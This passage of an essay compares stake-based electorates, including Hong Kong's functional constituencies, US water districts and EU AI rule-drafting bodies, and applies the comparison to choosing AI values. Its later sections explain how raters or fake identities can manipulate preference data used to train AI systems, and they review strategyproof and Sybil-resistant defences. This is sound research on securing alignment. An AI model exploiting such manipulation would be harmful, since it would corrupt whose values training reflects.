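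| Bavaria, 1947–1999 | 60 | The organisations themselves | Opinions, bills and objections that parliament could override | Leaders of associations | Abolished by referendum |
| Slovenia, since 1992 | 40 | Electors from organisations and local councils | Opinions, bills and a demand for a second vote | Local politicians and sector representatives | Still sits |
| Macau, 2013–2017 | 12 of 33 | Five sector colleges, without a contest | Full votes in the legislature | Mostly supporters of the government | Sector seats continue |

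Portugal, Italy and Yugoslavia were one-party states, so their chambers cannot show what functional representation does by itself. A ruler who controls the police, the press and the ballot will probably control any chamber, whatever it represents. Citizens elected Portugal's National Assembly directly by place of residence, but its members came from the single party and Salazar chose the candidates. If the Assembly was as obedient as the Corporative Chamber, then choosing members by occupation did not cause the Chamber's obedience.

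The regime could, however, shape the list of interests in the Chamber before anyone took a seat, because the state had created or licensed the organisations. A democratic government can also draw up such a list, as the French labour minister did, but organisations left off it can still campaign, sue or support another party.

Germany until 1933, Bavaria, Slovenia and Ireland had corporatist chambers without a dictatorship. These chambers were also weak, so Salazar's rule was not the only reason Portugal's had little influence. Their designers deliberately gave them little power, which fits Kelsen's prediction but is poor evidence that a stronger chamber would have failed. It also makes them a poor test of capture, since trades gain little from seats in a weak chamber. Hong Kong's functional members had a real veto, but Hong Kong was not a full democracy.

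Slovenia briefly had a stronger chamber under free elections. In 1990 the republic had not yet replaced its communist-era assembly, so employees voted for a Chamber of Associated Labour in the same month that citizens voted for the other two chambers. Demos, the coalition opposed to the former communists, won majorities in both of those but not in the workplace chamber. Workplace voting produced a different result even though no ruling party managed the nominations. Managers and employees may have feared what the coalition would do to their firms, or they may just have voted for colleagues they knew. The chamber lasted until 1992, when the assembly's single term ended.

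## Court rulings on votes given by occupation or property

Hong Kong residents asked the courts to strike down parts of the functional system once before the 1997 handover and once after it, and lost both times. They relied partly on Article 21 of the city's Bill of Rights, which guarantees permanent residents elections by "universal and equal suffrage" and allows only reasonable restrictions. The article comes from a United Nations treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

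### Lee Miu Ling and the right to an equal vote

In 1994 Lee Miu Ling and another resident sued the Attorney General over Governor Patten's reformed functional seats. Neither had a functional vote, and they objected that more than a million other people had a second vote. They also objected that votes in small functional constituencies counted for far more than votes in large ones. According to Young's *Judicial Review of Elections in Hong Kong* (2016), the High Court and the Court of Appeal dismissed the case, and the Privy Council in London refused to hear a further appeal in June 1996.

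The complaint about second votes failed because the Letters Patent, the colony's constitutional document, expressly allowed laws that gave some people a vote in addition to their geographical one. Justice Bokhary, in the Court of Appeal, held that this provision overrode the guarantee of equal suffrage, so he did not have to consider whether the extra votes were reasonable.

He asked whether "sensible and fair-minded people" would condemn the unequal weight of votes as irrational or disproportionate, and thought they would not, because functional constituencies by their "very nature" vary in size. This argument sets no obvious limit on the inequality. In 2012, by Young's figures, 135 insurance companies had one legislator and the new district council seats had one for every 643,951 voters, a ratio of about 4,770 to 1. Differences in size don't explain why a small sector should have as many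 seats as a large one. Justice Godfrey said the allocation of seats was "a matter with which this court can have nothing to do".

The judges also knew that a ruling for Lee would have left Hong Kong without a valid legislature, although Bokhary put this concern aside. Hong Kong's courts can now avoid this problem by suspending a ruling for a fixed period while the government writes a new law, as a judge did in 2009 after finding the ban on prisoners' voting unconstitutional. Young argues that a court could do the same with the functional seats if it found that a fairer arrangement was practicable.

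The judges in the 1990s considered a version of the system without corporate voters. Lee's complaint that only some voters had a second vote no longer applied from 2012, when every registered voter gained a functional vote. Most residents lost that vote in the 2021 overhaul.

### Chan Yu Nam and the corporate vote

The applicants in the later case were a taxi driver and a renovation worker. Both worked in industries that had seats, but neither could vote for them. The transport seat had only corporate voters, and construction workers could vote only if they were voting members of one of three trade associations.

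They argued that Article 26 of the Basic Law gives the right to vote to permanent residents, and that a company cannot be one. They also argued that corporate voting discriminated against people who could not afford to set up companies.

Justice Andrew Cheung rejected the challenge in December 2009. He found that the drafters of the Basic Law had meant corporate voting to continue after 1997, and concluded that Article 26 did not cover functional elections at all. A year later the Court of Appeal also rejected the challenge, on narrower grounds. Frank Stock, who gave its main reasons, held that guaranteeing a right to residents did not stop the legislature from also giving votes to others. He added that organisations had voted almost without interruption since the plans of 1984. The Court of Final Appeal refused to hear the case in January 2012, noting that the annexes to the Basic Law mention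 corporate bodies.

As Stock reads it, the article guarantees residents the vote but does not by itself limit how many companies may also vote.

The Court of Appeal's answer on wealth comes closest to justifying the vote by a voter's stake in the sector. The Department of Justice's *Constitutional Development and Cases on Electoral Law* (Basic Law Bulletin, 2012) reports that the court thought companies qualified because they were recognised as a "key player or stakeholder" in their sector, not because somebody had the money to form them. Taxi drivers also have a stake in transport, but they lacked recognition, which in that constituency meant a place on the list that David Webb had studied. Young regrets that the judges did not take the discrimination argument more seriously, though the judges also found fault with the applicants' standing to make it.

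These judges had to decide only whether the Basic Law allowed corporate voting, not whether it was politically wise. They therefore studied drafts, policy papers and official explanations, and made no findings about who controlled the corporate votes. They left the political question to the government. In January 2010 the minister responsible, Stephen Lam, told legislators that officials were inclined not to replace corporate votes with votes for directors or staff, partly because the parties disagreed, according to the government news report *Functional constituency debate 'long term'* (2010).

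### Stricter rulings on other elections

Hong Kong's judges were much less deferential about other elections. In *Chan Wah* (2000), the Court of Final Appeal considered village elections open only to indigenous villagers, meaning descendants through the male line of people who lived in the village in 1898. Two men who were lifelong residents of their villages could not vote. The court ruled in their favour, finding it unreasonable to exclude some villagers when a village representative acts for the whole village. The government then had to devise a new system for more than 600 villages.

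In a later case, Mandy Tam, the legislator for accountancy, sued the accountants' professional institute because it would not send her newsletters to its members, who were her voters. The judge said that her constitutional responsibilities extended beyond the interests of the profession. This remark could support an argument against functional seats. If a functional member legislates for everyone, the reasoning in *Chan Wah* suggests that everyone should have a say in choosing the member. No court has drawn that conclusion, and the Basic Law's provision for functional seats is a strong legal obstacle to it.

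Tam won, but only because the institute had distributed newsletters for earlier members and so had to treat her equally. She had no legal right to see its register, according to the South China Morning Post editorial *Functional constituencies must be made more accountable*. The case also shows a weakness in G. D. H. Cole's hope that an organised occupation would supervise its representative, because the organisation's officers may control how members and their representative reach each other.

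Young attributes the contrast between strict and lenient rulings to Beijing's interest in the subject. Judges were willing to strike down rules about village elections or prisoners, but they left the central features of the political system to negotiation between governments. In 2016 he feared that they would become even more deferential. Later rulings fit that prediction. In 2023 the High Court upheld a rule that candidates for district councils need nominations from three local committees. The applicant's lawyers argued that three quarters of the candidates were themselves committee members, RTHK (2023) reported. In 2026 the Court of Final Appeal upheld the offence of urging people to cast blank votes or abstain, according to Matrix Chambers' *HKSAR v So Tsun Fung* (2026).

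### The UN committee's view

The UN Human Rights Committee, whose independent experts monitor the treaty on which Article 21 is based, reached the opposite conclusion. In 1995 it found that functional seats gave undue weight to the views of business and discriminated among voters by property and function. It criticised Hong Kong's electoral system again in 2006 and 2013.

When Britain extended the treaty to Hong Kong in 1976, it reserved the right not to set up an elected legislature there. The committee thought that once such a legislature existed, its elections had to meet the treaty's standards, and the trial judge in Lee's case took a similar view. Cheung, in the corporate voting case, replied that the reservation had still been in full effect in 1990, when China adopted the Basic Law.

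The committee's findings do not bind Hong Kong's courts. The committee also had an easier question to answer, since it could compare the seats directly with the treaty, while the judges had to reconcile a promise of equality with constitutional texts that provided for the seats. The judgments are therefore good evidence of what Hong Kong's constitution allowed, but weak evidence that the arrangement was fair.

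### The bribery conviction after the 1991 election

Small electorates are vulnerable to bribery, and one case reached a criminal court. In 1991 Gilbert Leung won the functional seat for the Regional Council, which ran local services in the New Territories. Only the council's members, about three dozen people, could vote, so a few personal approaches mattered more than the candidates' arguments. Leung had tried to bribe two councillors to vote for him.

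A court convicted him in 1993 on two counts under section 4 of the bribery ordinance and one other count, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Hong Kong anti-corruption drive* (1993). He received three years in prison. The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Members database* records that he held the seat until 31 May 1993.

Two votes were more than 5 per cent of that electorate. Buying the same share of the education register in 2025 would have required approaching about 4,000 teachers, any of whom could have reported it to the police. The British and Hong Kong governments cited a recent corruption case when they defended Patten's plan for larger constituencies.

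A single conviction cannot show how common bribery was, because the courts only hear about bribes that somebody reports. Bribery and vote-rigging also happen in larger electorates. In 2021 a court jailed 11 people over a scheme to register 118 voters with false qualifications for the 2016 information technology election, according to *Eleven jailed for bribery and vote-rigging in ITFC of 2016 LegCo Election* (2021), a notice from the ICAC, the city's anti-corruption agency. Those 118 voters made up only about 1 per cent of the register.

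### One vote for every $100 of land

American courts have considered a purer form of voting by stake. In 1964 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Reynolds v. Sims* that state legislatures must follow the principle of one person, one vote, and later cases extended this rule to counties and school boards. The court left open whether a special-purpose body could give more influence to the people it affected most.

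That question came up in California, where the law let landowners form districts to store and distribute water. The Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District covered 193,000 acres of farmland and had 77 residents, 18 of them children. Landowners, including companies and people who lived elsewhere, elected its directors, and each had one vote for every $100 or fraction of $100 of assessed land value. Tenants and other residents without land could not vote.

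In *Salyer Land Co. v. Tulare Water District* (1973), the US Supreme Court considered a water district in which the J.G. Boswell Company owned 61,665 acres, about a third of the land, and had 37,825 votes. Three small owners with less than four acres between them had one vote each. When the district built a $2.5 million connection to the state aqueduct, it charged every acre $13.26, so Boswell paid $817,685 and the three small owners paid $46 in total. Boswell therefore paid more per vote, about $22 compared with $15 for the small owners.

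The justices upheld the scheme by six votes to three. Justice William Rehnquist wrote for the majority that one person, one vote does not apply to a public body that has a special, limited purpose and whose activities disproportionately affect the group that votes. The voting rules for such a body need only have a rational connection to its objectives. The district qualified because it provided no schools, roads, police or other general services, and the landowners paid all its costs.

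Rehnquist also thought landowners might never have formed the district without a dominant voice in it, since the district could place a charge on their land. Officials used the same argument from cooperation for Hong Kong's business seats, but it is stronger here because the landowners were putting up their own property.

The residents replied that the district's decisions affected them too. Rehnquist answered that this argument went too far, because farmers pass on their costs and so distant food shoppers are also affected. That is a fair objection to giving a vote to everyone a decision touches, however slightly, but a poor answer to residents whose houses could flood.

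### The flood of 1969

According to Justice William Douglas's dissent, the authorities protected the basin in 1952 by holding river water in the neighbouring Buena Vista Lake. When the rivers that run into the basin flooded in 1969, the board voted 6–4 to put aside a motion to start diverting water there, and 88,000 of the district's 193,000 acres flooded. A resident named Ellison, who owned no farmland and had no vote, lived in a house 15½ feet below the flood's highest level.

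According to Douglas, the board refused because Boswell had a long lease on farmland in the Buena Vista basin and wanted to plant crops there. He added that Boswell had enough votes to elect a majority of the directors and that the district had held no election since 1947, although the law provided for one every two years.

Boswell's motive is the least certain part of this account. The trial court decided the case on written statements and briefs, so nobody cross-examined the directors. The majority opinion does not mention the 6–4 vote and treats flood control as incidental to the district's work of storing water.

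If Douglas was right, the scheme failed even by its own standard, because votes followed the value of land inside the district while the company's decisive interest was a lease outside it. Applying Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey's principle would have meant measuring everything each person stood to gain or lose from the decision, including Ellison's home. Allocating votes by land value can be badly wrong for deciding where to send a flood, even if it is reasonable for sharing the cost of a canal.

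Small owners did have one protection. A new project needed a majority of the voters as well as a majority of the votes, so the 190 smallest owners, with only 2.34 per cent of the land, could together block one. This rule resembles Hong Kong's split voting, but it applied to projects and not to the election of directors, and it did not help residents without land.

The majority also reasoned that, if tenants could vote, large landowners could create extra voters by granting short leases to loyal employees, a concern familiar from Hong Kong's registers. But the rule excluded genuine long-term tenants too, who could vote only if their landlord gave them a proxy.

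### Voters who grew fewer and customers who grew many

Eight years later the court applied the same test to a much larger body. The Salt River district in Arizona delivered water to 236,000 acres and gave landowners votes according to acreage. It had also become an electricity company, and by 1980 about 240,000 customers in and around Phoenix supplied 98 per cent of its income, according to the US Supreme Court's *Ball v. James* (1981). Residents with little or no land sued for a vote.

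The challengers lost by five votes to four. Justice Potter Stewart, writing for the majority, described the electricity business as incidental to the district's main purpose of storing and delivering water, and said its customers were in the same position as customers of any other firm. Only the landowners had put up capital, and only their land secured the district's bonds.

Both sides had agreed before trial that water was the primary purpose, and the majority relied on this. Such agreements may reflect legal tactics as much as how an organisation actually works. Justice Byron White, dissenting, objected that the agreed statement described the district's history, and that a business producing nearly all the income could hardly be minor.

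White's best evidence was that electricity income had covered about 83 per cent of the cost of the water system over ten years. In 1974 the water operations ran about $14 million short, and electricity income made up the difference. That would be about $58 for each of 240,000 customers, or about $59 for each acre in the district, which comes to $59,000 for someone with 1,000 acres. The comparison is rough because the customer figure is from 1980, but it fits the pattern Mancur Olson's theory predicts, in which many people each bear a small cost and a few gain a lot.

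Stewart replied that the subsidy was roughly what a comparable private company would have paid its shareholders in dividends. On this view the customers lost nothing, because they would have paid for a private company's profit anyway. However, a state commission set private companies' prices, while the landowners' own board set the district's, so the district's customers had neither a vote nor a regulator.

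The landowners had also helped write the voting rules. Arizona's 1922 law gave each landowner in such a district an equal vote. Many members of the association that ran the irrigation works opposed forming a district on those terms, and in 1936 the legislature changed the law at the association's request.

This is some of the best evidence of capture from any stake-based electorate, because the group gained a lasting benefit, got a rule it had asked for, and controlled the board. But Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture also requires a departure from the public interest, and Arizona's elected legislature may have wanted cheap water for farms.

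### Hong Kong's seats under the American test

American rulings have no force in Hong Kong, but their test is useful for judging when it is reasonable to limit the vote to people with a particular stake. The functional constituencies fail both parts. The Legislative Council deals with taxes, crime, schools and all other legislation, so its purpose is general. Its laws bind all 7.5 million residents, few of whom have a functional vote.

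The seats also lack the balance between votes and burdens that helped persuade the court to uphold the Tulare scheme. Hong Kong's banks do not pay for the city's government in proportion to their votes, and a small bank has the same vote as a large one.

A body elected by one occupation to deal only with that occupation's affairs, as Cole's guilds were meant to be, would have a better chance of passing the test. Yet the Salt River district also began with a narrow purpose, and it kept its old electorate while its business spread to half the state's population. Courts therefore need to repeat the test as a body's work changes, and the result depends heavily on who describes the body's purpose.

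Justice Lewis Powell, whose vote was necessary to the majority in *Ball*, relied on a further safeguard. The state legislature, which all Arizona's voters elected equally, could change the district's rules. It had done so in 1976, when it added four directors for whom each landowner had one vote. Hong Kong had no equally elected body above the functional members. Under the rules in force before 2021, changing how the Council was formed took two thirds of its members, the chief executive's consent and Beijing's acceptance. In a chamber of 60, all 30 geographical members together would still have needed the votes of ten functional members to abolish the functional seats.

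## Stake-based publics in the making of AI rules and values

### A base that changes with the decision

American courts let a public body with a narrow purpose limit its voters to the people it chiefly affects. The same idea could apply to AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to idealise the wishes of everyone alive, but the extrapolation base, meaning the group whose wishes are idealised, could instead change with each decision and contain only the people that decision affects. An AI that plans bus timetables would idealise the wishes of passengers, drivers and people living along the routes, and an AI that sorts hospital patients would use a different group.

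Several writers on AI have come close to combining the idealising, which comes from Yudkowsky, with the changing membership, which comes from the all-affected principle. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) treats both governments and AI agents as "alignment systems". Some are local and serve the will of part of humanity, as a town's government does, while others are global, like the United Nations. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects adding up everybody's preferences and would have an AI follow standards that its stakeholders have agreed on. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) makes the weaker claim that people have a right to contribute to discussions about technologies that deeply affect them.

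The best argument for a changing base is relevance, because values everyone shares are too general to settle whether a 4 am bus should run.

One difficulty is deciding what counts as being affected. Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, considers giving a say to everyone a decision affects, to everyone subject to it, or to everyone who shares national, social or cultural ties. Valentini concludes that neither being affected nor being subject, the two leading candidates, fits every case. In medicine, the two can easily pick out different parties. A patient whom an AI sends home is subject to its decision, while an insurer that saves money as a result is only affected by it.

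Another difficulty is that the affected group depends on the options. A ward's patients belong in the base if closing the ward is an option, but not if somebody leaves that option out. Whoever writes the options therefore chooses the voters, and an AI making thousands of decisions a day might have to do both itself. Yudkowsky's base avoids the problem because it already includes everyone alive, so nobody has to list the affected people and nobody can gain by getting onto such a list.

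### The EU's Code of Practice

Nobody has built an AI on such a base, so the closest evidence comes from bodies that write AI rules and admit people because they have a stake. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 left many details to bodies like these. For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, it provided for a Code of Practice that companies could choose to sign. Euronews (2025) reported that the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed 13 experts in September 2024 to draft the Code, and that some 1,000 participants could comment.

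Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* gives the most detailed account of who took part. The Observatory and its partner, LobbyControl, campaign against corporate lobbying, so their figures deserve more trust than their characterisations. They report that officials approved nearly 400 organisations to take part. Just over 30 were companies that build AI models, 15 of them American, and these 30 or so companies had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. The other 350 or so organisations attended working groups and large plenary meetings. They submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and officials normally considered the top ten. During meetings they could not unmute themselves, though they could react with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft.

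Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" the model developers. The developers were outnumbered, making up fewer than one in ten participants. But the participants did not vote on the text, so access to the people writing it mattered more than headcount.

Some of the developers' requests succeeded. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for the Code to make "large-scale, illegal discrimination" an optional risk rather than one companies must assess, and the third draft did so. That draft also replaced a duty to check the copyright status of other people's datasets with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information. The evidence of sector influence is better for the Code than for Hong Kong's bills, because nobody has systematically compared drafts of those bills in this way.

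It still does not show that lobbying caused the changes. The US government was also pressing for a weaker Code, and the Commission had promised to lighten regulation. The Observatory also found that the consultants helping to run the process had business ties to Microsoft, Google and Amazon. According to Euronews, in June 2025 it announced a complaint about this to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. A professor of public management told the Observatory that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

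The industry denied that it had got its way. *AI Act* (2025), a statement from the technology trade association CCIA Europe, called the final Code of July 2025 a "disproportionate burden", and Meta refused to sign it. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper, described the drafting groups as led by civil society. But Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the Code was "aligned with" the needs of "AI stakeholders", as AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported.

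The developers' leverage came mainly from their freedom to refuse to sign. A voluntary code is useless if no large developer signs it, so the drafters had to offer enough to bring them in. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, say that the Commission again gave a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end. The developers' leverage is a stake in the looser sense of what a company could do to the project. It gave a few firms a great deal of influence, but influence alone does not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture.

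### The standards committee

Technical standards supply the details of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. A company that follows an approved standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act. JTC 21, a joint committee of two private European standards bodies, is writing these standards.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) identified, mostly through LinkedIn, 143 people who said they belonged to the committee or whom colleagues named as members. Of these, 55 per cent worked for companies (54) or consultancies (24). Another 23 people came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

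National delegations hold the votes. A company can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch, so a multinational may have a say in many delegations and a small German firm in only one. One expert recalled that seven people from seven countries were agreeing with each other before the expert realised that "they all have the same line manager". David Webb found a similar pattern among Hong Kong's transport voters. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three delegations, though heads must present the position their national committee has agreed. EU law recognises one organisation each for small firms, consumers, workers and environmental groups, but none of the four has a vote.

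In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission accepted that industry still provided most participants and called this natural for technical work. But it later told the Ombudsman, who had opened an inquiry, that a March 2025 questionnaire showed civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

Both counts are weak. The Observatory found only 143 of more than 200 members, and the questionnaire covers only those who answered it. "Independents" may also include consultants, whom the Observatory counted with industry. The Commission admits that it has no official figures. The committee's internal platform lists the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer, so an outsider has even less information than Webb had.

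The evidence on outcomes is more mixed than one would expect from the membership figures. American firms pushed for the committee to adopt an existing international standard on managing AI, which a Microsoft employee had edited. Other experts objected that the standard dealt with risks to an organisation, not to the public. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year, and the Commission eventually ruled the international standard unsuitable. Several people on the committee suspected that the delay itself suited the large companies.

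Smaller interests also hold some useful positions. The small firms' organisation chairs the group drafting the standard on risk management, and the trade unions lead a group on inclusiveness. The EU pays the four recognised organisations about €4.2 million a year for all their standards work, not just AI. The Commission can also refuse to approve a finished standard. Academics cited in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* want the Commission to write specifications itself, through a more open process, now that the committee is going to miss its deadline.

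### Asking a sample of the public

Two AI companies have consulted people with no particular stake. In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 American adults, roughly representative of the population, what rules a chatbot should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes the method. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers merged similar statements and turned those with wide support into 75 principles, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own.

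They then trained one small model on the public's list and another on the company's. The two were about equally capable and helpful, but the one trained on the public's list showed less social bias. Anthropic did not release that model as a product, but in 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disabled people, to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

OpenAI's survey had a wider reach but was less directly connected to training a model. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. An AI system ranked the same answers according to the company's published rules, the Model Spec. The people and the AI agreed about 80 per cent of the time, and disagreed mostly over political speech, sexual content and criticism of pseudoscience.

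OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. Its staff adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, for reasons such as the risk that a permissive rule might allow mass political persuasion. They did not check the final wording with the participants. The survey changed a rulebook that guides later models, but OpenAI did not measure the effect on any model's behaviour.

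Random or quota sampling makes it hard to game membership, since people cannot volunteer themselves or their subsidiaries. The organiser still chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers. In this respect the two consultations resemble Portugal's Corporative Chamber more than Hong Kong's Legislative Council. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) mentions gathering views from representative samples "or from communities most affected" as if these were similar exercises. But a sample of 1,000 Americans might contain nobody with a rare disease, so the choice between the two methods matters a great deal for some decisions.

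### Protecting preference data from manipulation

When developers train an AI system on paid raters' comparisons of answers, an algorithm learns a score for each answer. Under the usual method, an answer's rank depends on its average win rate against all the others, much as in the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate a point for every rival ranked below it. A rater can therefore lower the rank of a strong answer that competes with their favorite by marking it worse than every other answer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) accordingly treats raters as voters with reasons to vote tactically.

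*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a rater gaining by misreporting their preferences. Suppose one rater cares only about warmth and another only about detail. Answer A scores ½ on both qualities, and answer B scores ¾ on warmth and 0 on detail. If both raters are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B has ¾, so the system learns to give A. If the first rater pretends to dislike detail as much as they like warmth, A appears to be worth 0 to them and ½ to the other rater. B's apparent total is still ¾, so the system learns to give B. The first rater's real benefit rises from ½ to ¾, and the other rater's falls from ½ to 0.

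A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with *k* raters and in the worst case, any strategyproof method delivers at most 1/*k* of the total benefit of the best policy. Their proof uses the classic result that a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

As a compromise, they estimate how much weight each rater puts on each quality and take the median, which does not move when a report at the end of the range is exaggerated. The remaining gain from lying shrinks in proportion to √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the number of qualities and *n* the number of comparisons per rater, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The guarantee relies on assumptions about how freely an AI can combine the qualities, and on good data from every rater. They also assume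 that the raters represent the population, which would be false if the register were manipulated.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that adding near-copies of an existing answer can substantially change the scores that standard preference learning produces. Their alternative gives similar answers a shared weight, so that two near-copies count for little more than one, and they prove that it is robust to such copies. In a test with simulated raters and descriptions of Paris, extra copies moved art ahead of romance as the favourite topic under the standard method but changed little under theirs. The method protects against copied answers, which are the equivalent of candidates, but not against copied voters.

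It is harder to stop one participant from posing as many, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) warns that democratic approaches to alignment invite such attacks, and *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) reviews how little voting rules can do to prevent them. If voters may hold any preferences, the only rule under which nobody ever gains by casting several different ballots is one that ignores the ballots. For some restricted choices there are rules that work, but they accept an option either only if at least one person votes for it or only if everyone does. Adding copies of a voter cannot change whether either condition is met, but neither rule would be much use for governing.

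*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) measures the gain from using false identities in a related setting, where a scheme divides credit among the people who supplied training data. A contributor who split into three identities multiplied their share by 2.4 when every identity got equal credit, and by 1.6 under the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit by contribution. Grouping the identities by their true owner eliminated the gain. Grouping them by the similarity of their data left it at 1.6 unless the identities had also submitted duplicates. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no method can always tell from reports alone whether they come from independent observers, because independent observers may submit identical reports and very different reports may be reworkings of a single observation.

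*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and Ozdaglar, 2025) proposes a method that infers from raters' comparisons what share of them could hold each view, gives each view influence in proportion, and limits what a group can gain by manipulation. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) uses raters' demographic details to build a representative panel from an unrepresentative pool. Both methods would reduce the influence of a small group with a large share of the seats, though the second depends on the demographic details being true.

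### A triage system with four seats

Suppose a regional health service sets up a council to choose the values of a triage AI, which decides how soon each patient sees a doctor. Patients, clinicians, hospital firms and insurers each elect one member.

| Group | Members | Share of the council per member | Weight compared with a patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000,000 | 0.000025% | 1 |
| Clinicians | 20,000 | 0.00125% | 50 |
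| Hospital firms | 40 | 0.625% | 25,000 |
| Insurers | 10 | 2.5% | 100,000 |

One insurer then reorganises into 20 subsidiaries, each with its own licence and vote. It now holds 20 of the 29 votes on the register (69 per cent), up from one of 10, and chooses the insurers' member by itself. Ten subsidiaries would have been enough, since the other insurers have only nine votes. Anyone who tried the same among the patients would need more than a million extra names to be sure of winning.

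If the company also registered 41 clinics as hospital firms, it would have 41 of the 81 votes in that group and control half the council. The council members representing 1,020,000 patients and clinicians could then at best tie a vote.

Strategyproof methods, which give members no reason to misstate their preferences, do little to limit the influence a company gains by controlling more than one seat. Suppose each council member says, on a scale from 0 to 10, how much the AI should consider cost. Patients say 1, clinicians 2, hospital firms 4 and insurers 8. The average is 3.75 and the median, halfway between the middle two, is 3. If the insurers' member exaggerates and says 10, the average rises to 4.25 but the median stays at 3. If one company controls both the hospital and insurer seats and honestly says 8 in each, the median rises to 5.

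Counting all companies with the same owner as one voter would return the insurer to one vote in ten, if officials could trace the owners. Giving everyone an equal vote in a single electorate would make the subsidiaries pointless, because they would have 20 votes out of 1,020,069. Patients would then outvote clinicians by 50 to 1, so clinicians would have to rely on persuasion.

The American test depends on who bears the burden as well as on how narrow the purpose is. Even if triage is a narrow purpose, like storing water, the burden here falls mainly on the patients. The company also cannot appeal to the wisdom of large electorates. The usual argument for it is Condorcet's jury theorem. Steingrüber and Baum point out that the theorem's basic form needs voters who judge independently and are more often right than wrong, and twenty subsidiaries with one owner do not judge independently.

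### Whether idealising values cures capture

A supporter of extrapolation might answer that none of this matters, because the insurer's people, once idealised, might care about patients as much as anyone does.

*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* usefully pictures what each person wants as a table, in which extrapolation corrects the entries that rest on false information. These corrections change the contents of the rows, but they do not add a row for someone left out, delete the 19 surplus rows of a company that has one for each of its 20 subsidiaries, or change how much each row counts.

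In the triage example, suppose idealisation brings the four groups closer together, so that patients and clinicians both say 2, hospital firms 3 and insurers 5. The average improves from 3.75 to 3. But a headcount would give almost 2, and if the company held both business seats the average would be 3.5. The weights would stop mattering only if every group ended up at the same number.

The argument therefore depends on how far idealised people would agree. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) objects that extrapolation treats moral disagreements as the result of misunderstanding or too little time to think. Insurers and patients may know the same facts and still disagree about how much delay is acceptable to save money. Yudkowsky's answer to disagreement was that the AI should act only where people's wishes agree. This is a strong safeguard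 when the base is everyone alive, but a weaker one when the base is small, because ten insurers will agree on many things that a million patients would not.

Companies raise a further problem because a subsidiary with no staff has no wishes for the AI to idealise. If the AI idealised the owner's wishes instead, it would count someone with 20 subsidiaries 20 times. It could also idealise the company's purpose, but an insurer idealised this way might only be better informed about how to cut costs.

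The best reply available is that the idealised members might see that the register was unfair and vote to widen it. But this relies on the generosity of those already on the register, and somebody still has to draw up the first one.

Even with a perfect register, someone must still choose how to combine people's wishes. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* criticises three methods that rescale each person's preferences so that an AI can add them up fairly. These methods seem reasonable for weighing moral theories against each other, but they create a problem when an AI applies them to billions of people.

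*Position* (2026) proposes minimum standards of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness that even humanity's idealised wishes could not override. For the triage system, a similar rule might forbid delaying emergency treatment to save money, whoever held the seats. Someone would have to write the rule, but outsiders would not need a vote to benefit from it.

### Where the comparison with chambers fails

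A chatbot can treat its users differently, whereas a legislature passes one law for everybody. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives an example in which 60 per cent of raters like direct answers and 40 per cent like careful qualifications. Training on the average gives everyone directness, although the AI could give each person what they prefer. People have less reason to fight over seats where an AI can do this, but a triage system with one free bed cannot give a bed to every patient.

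The raters who train AI systems are also unlike Hong Kong's corporate voters. Most are paid for the work and have no particular interest in the result, and no sector chose them. A developer can ignore their answers, as OpenAI did with some of its survey results, while a legislature's votes have legal force. The developer is therefore usually best placed to control an AI's values, and outside groups are a more distant threat.

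Stake-based publics for AI are in some ways easier to manipulate than functional constituencies. From 2021, seven-member unions in Hong Kong had to wait three years for a vote. An online process without a similar check is vulnerable to one person opening a hundred accounts in an afternoon.

Other differences make capture easier to detect. A developer can retrain a small model without one group's data and compare the two versions, whereas nobody can rerun Hong Kong's 2012 legislature without its finance member. If removing ten insurers from a million contributors noticeably changes how long patients wait, the developer has found a problem with the weights that a voter register would not reveal.
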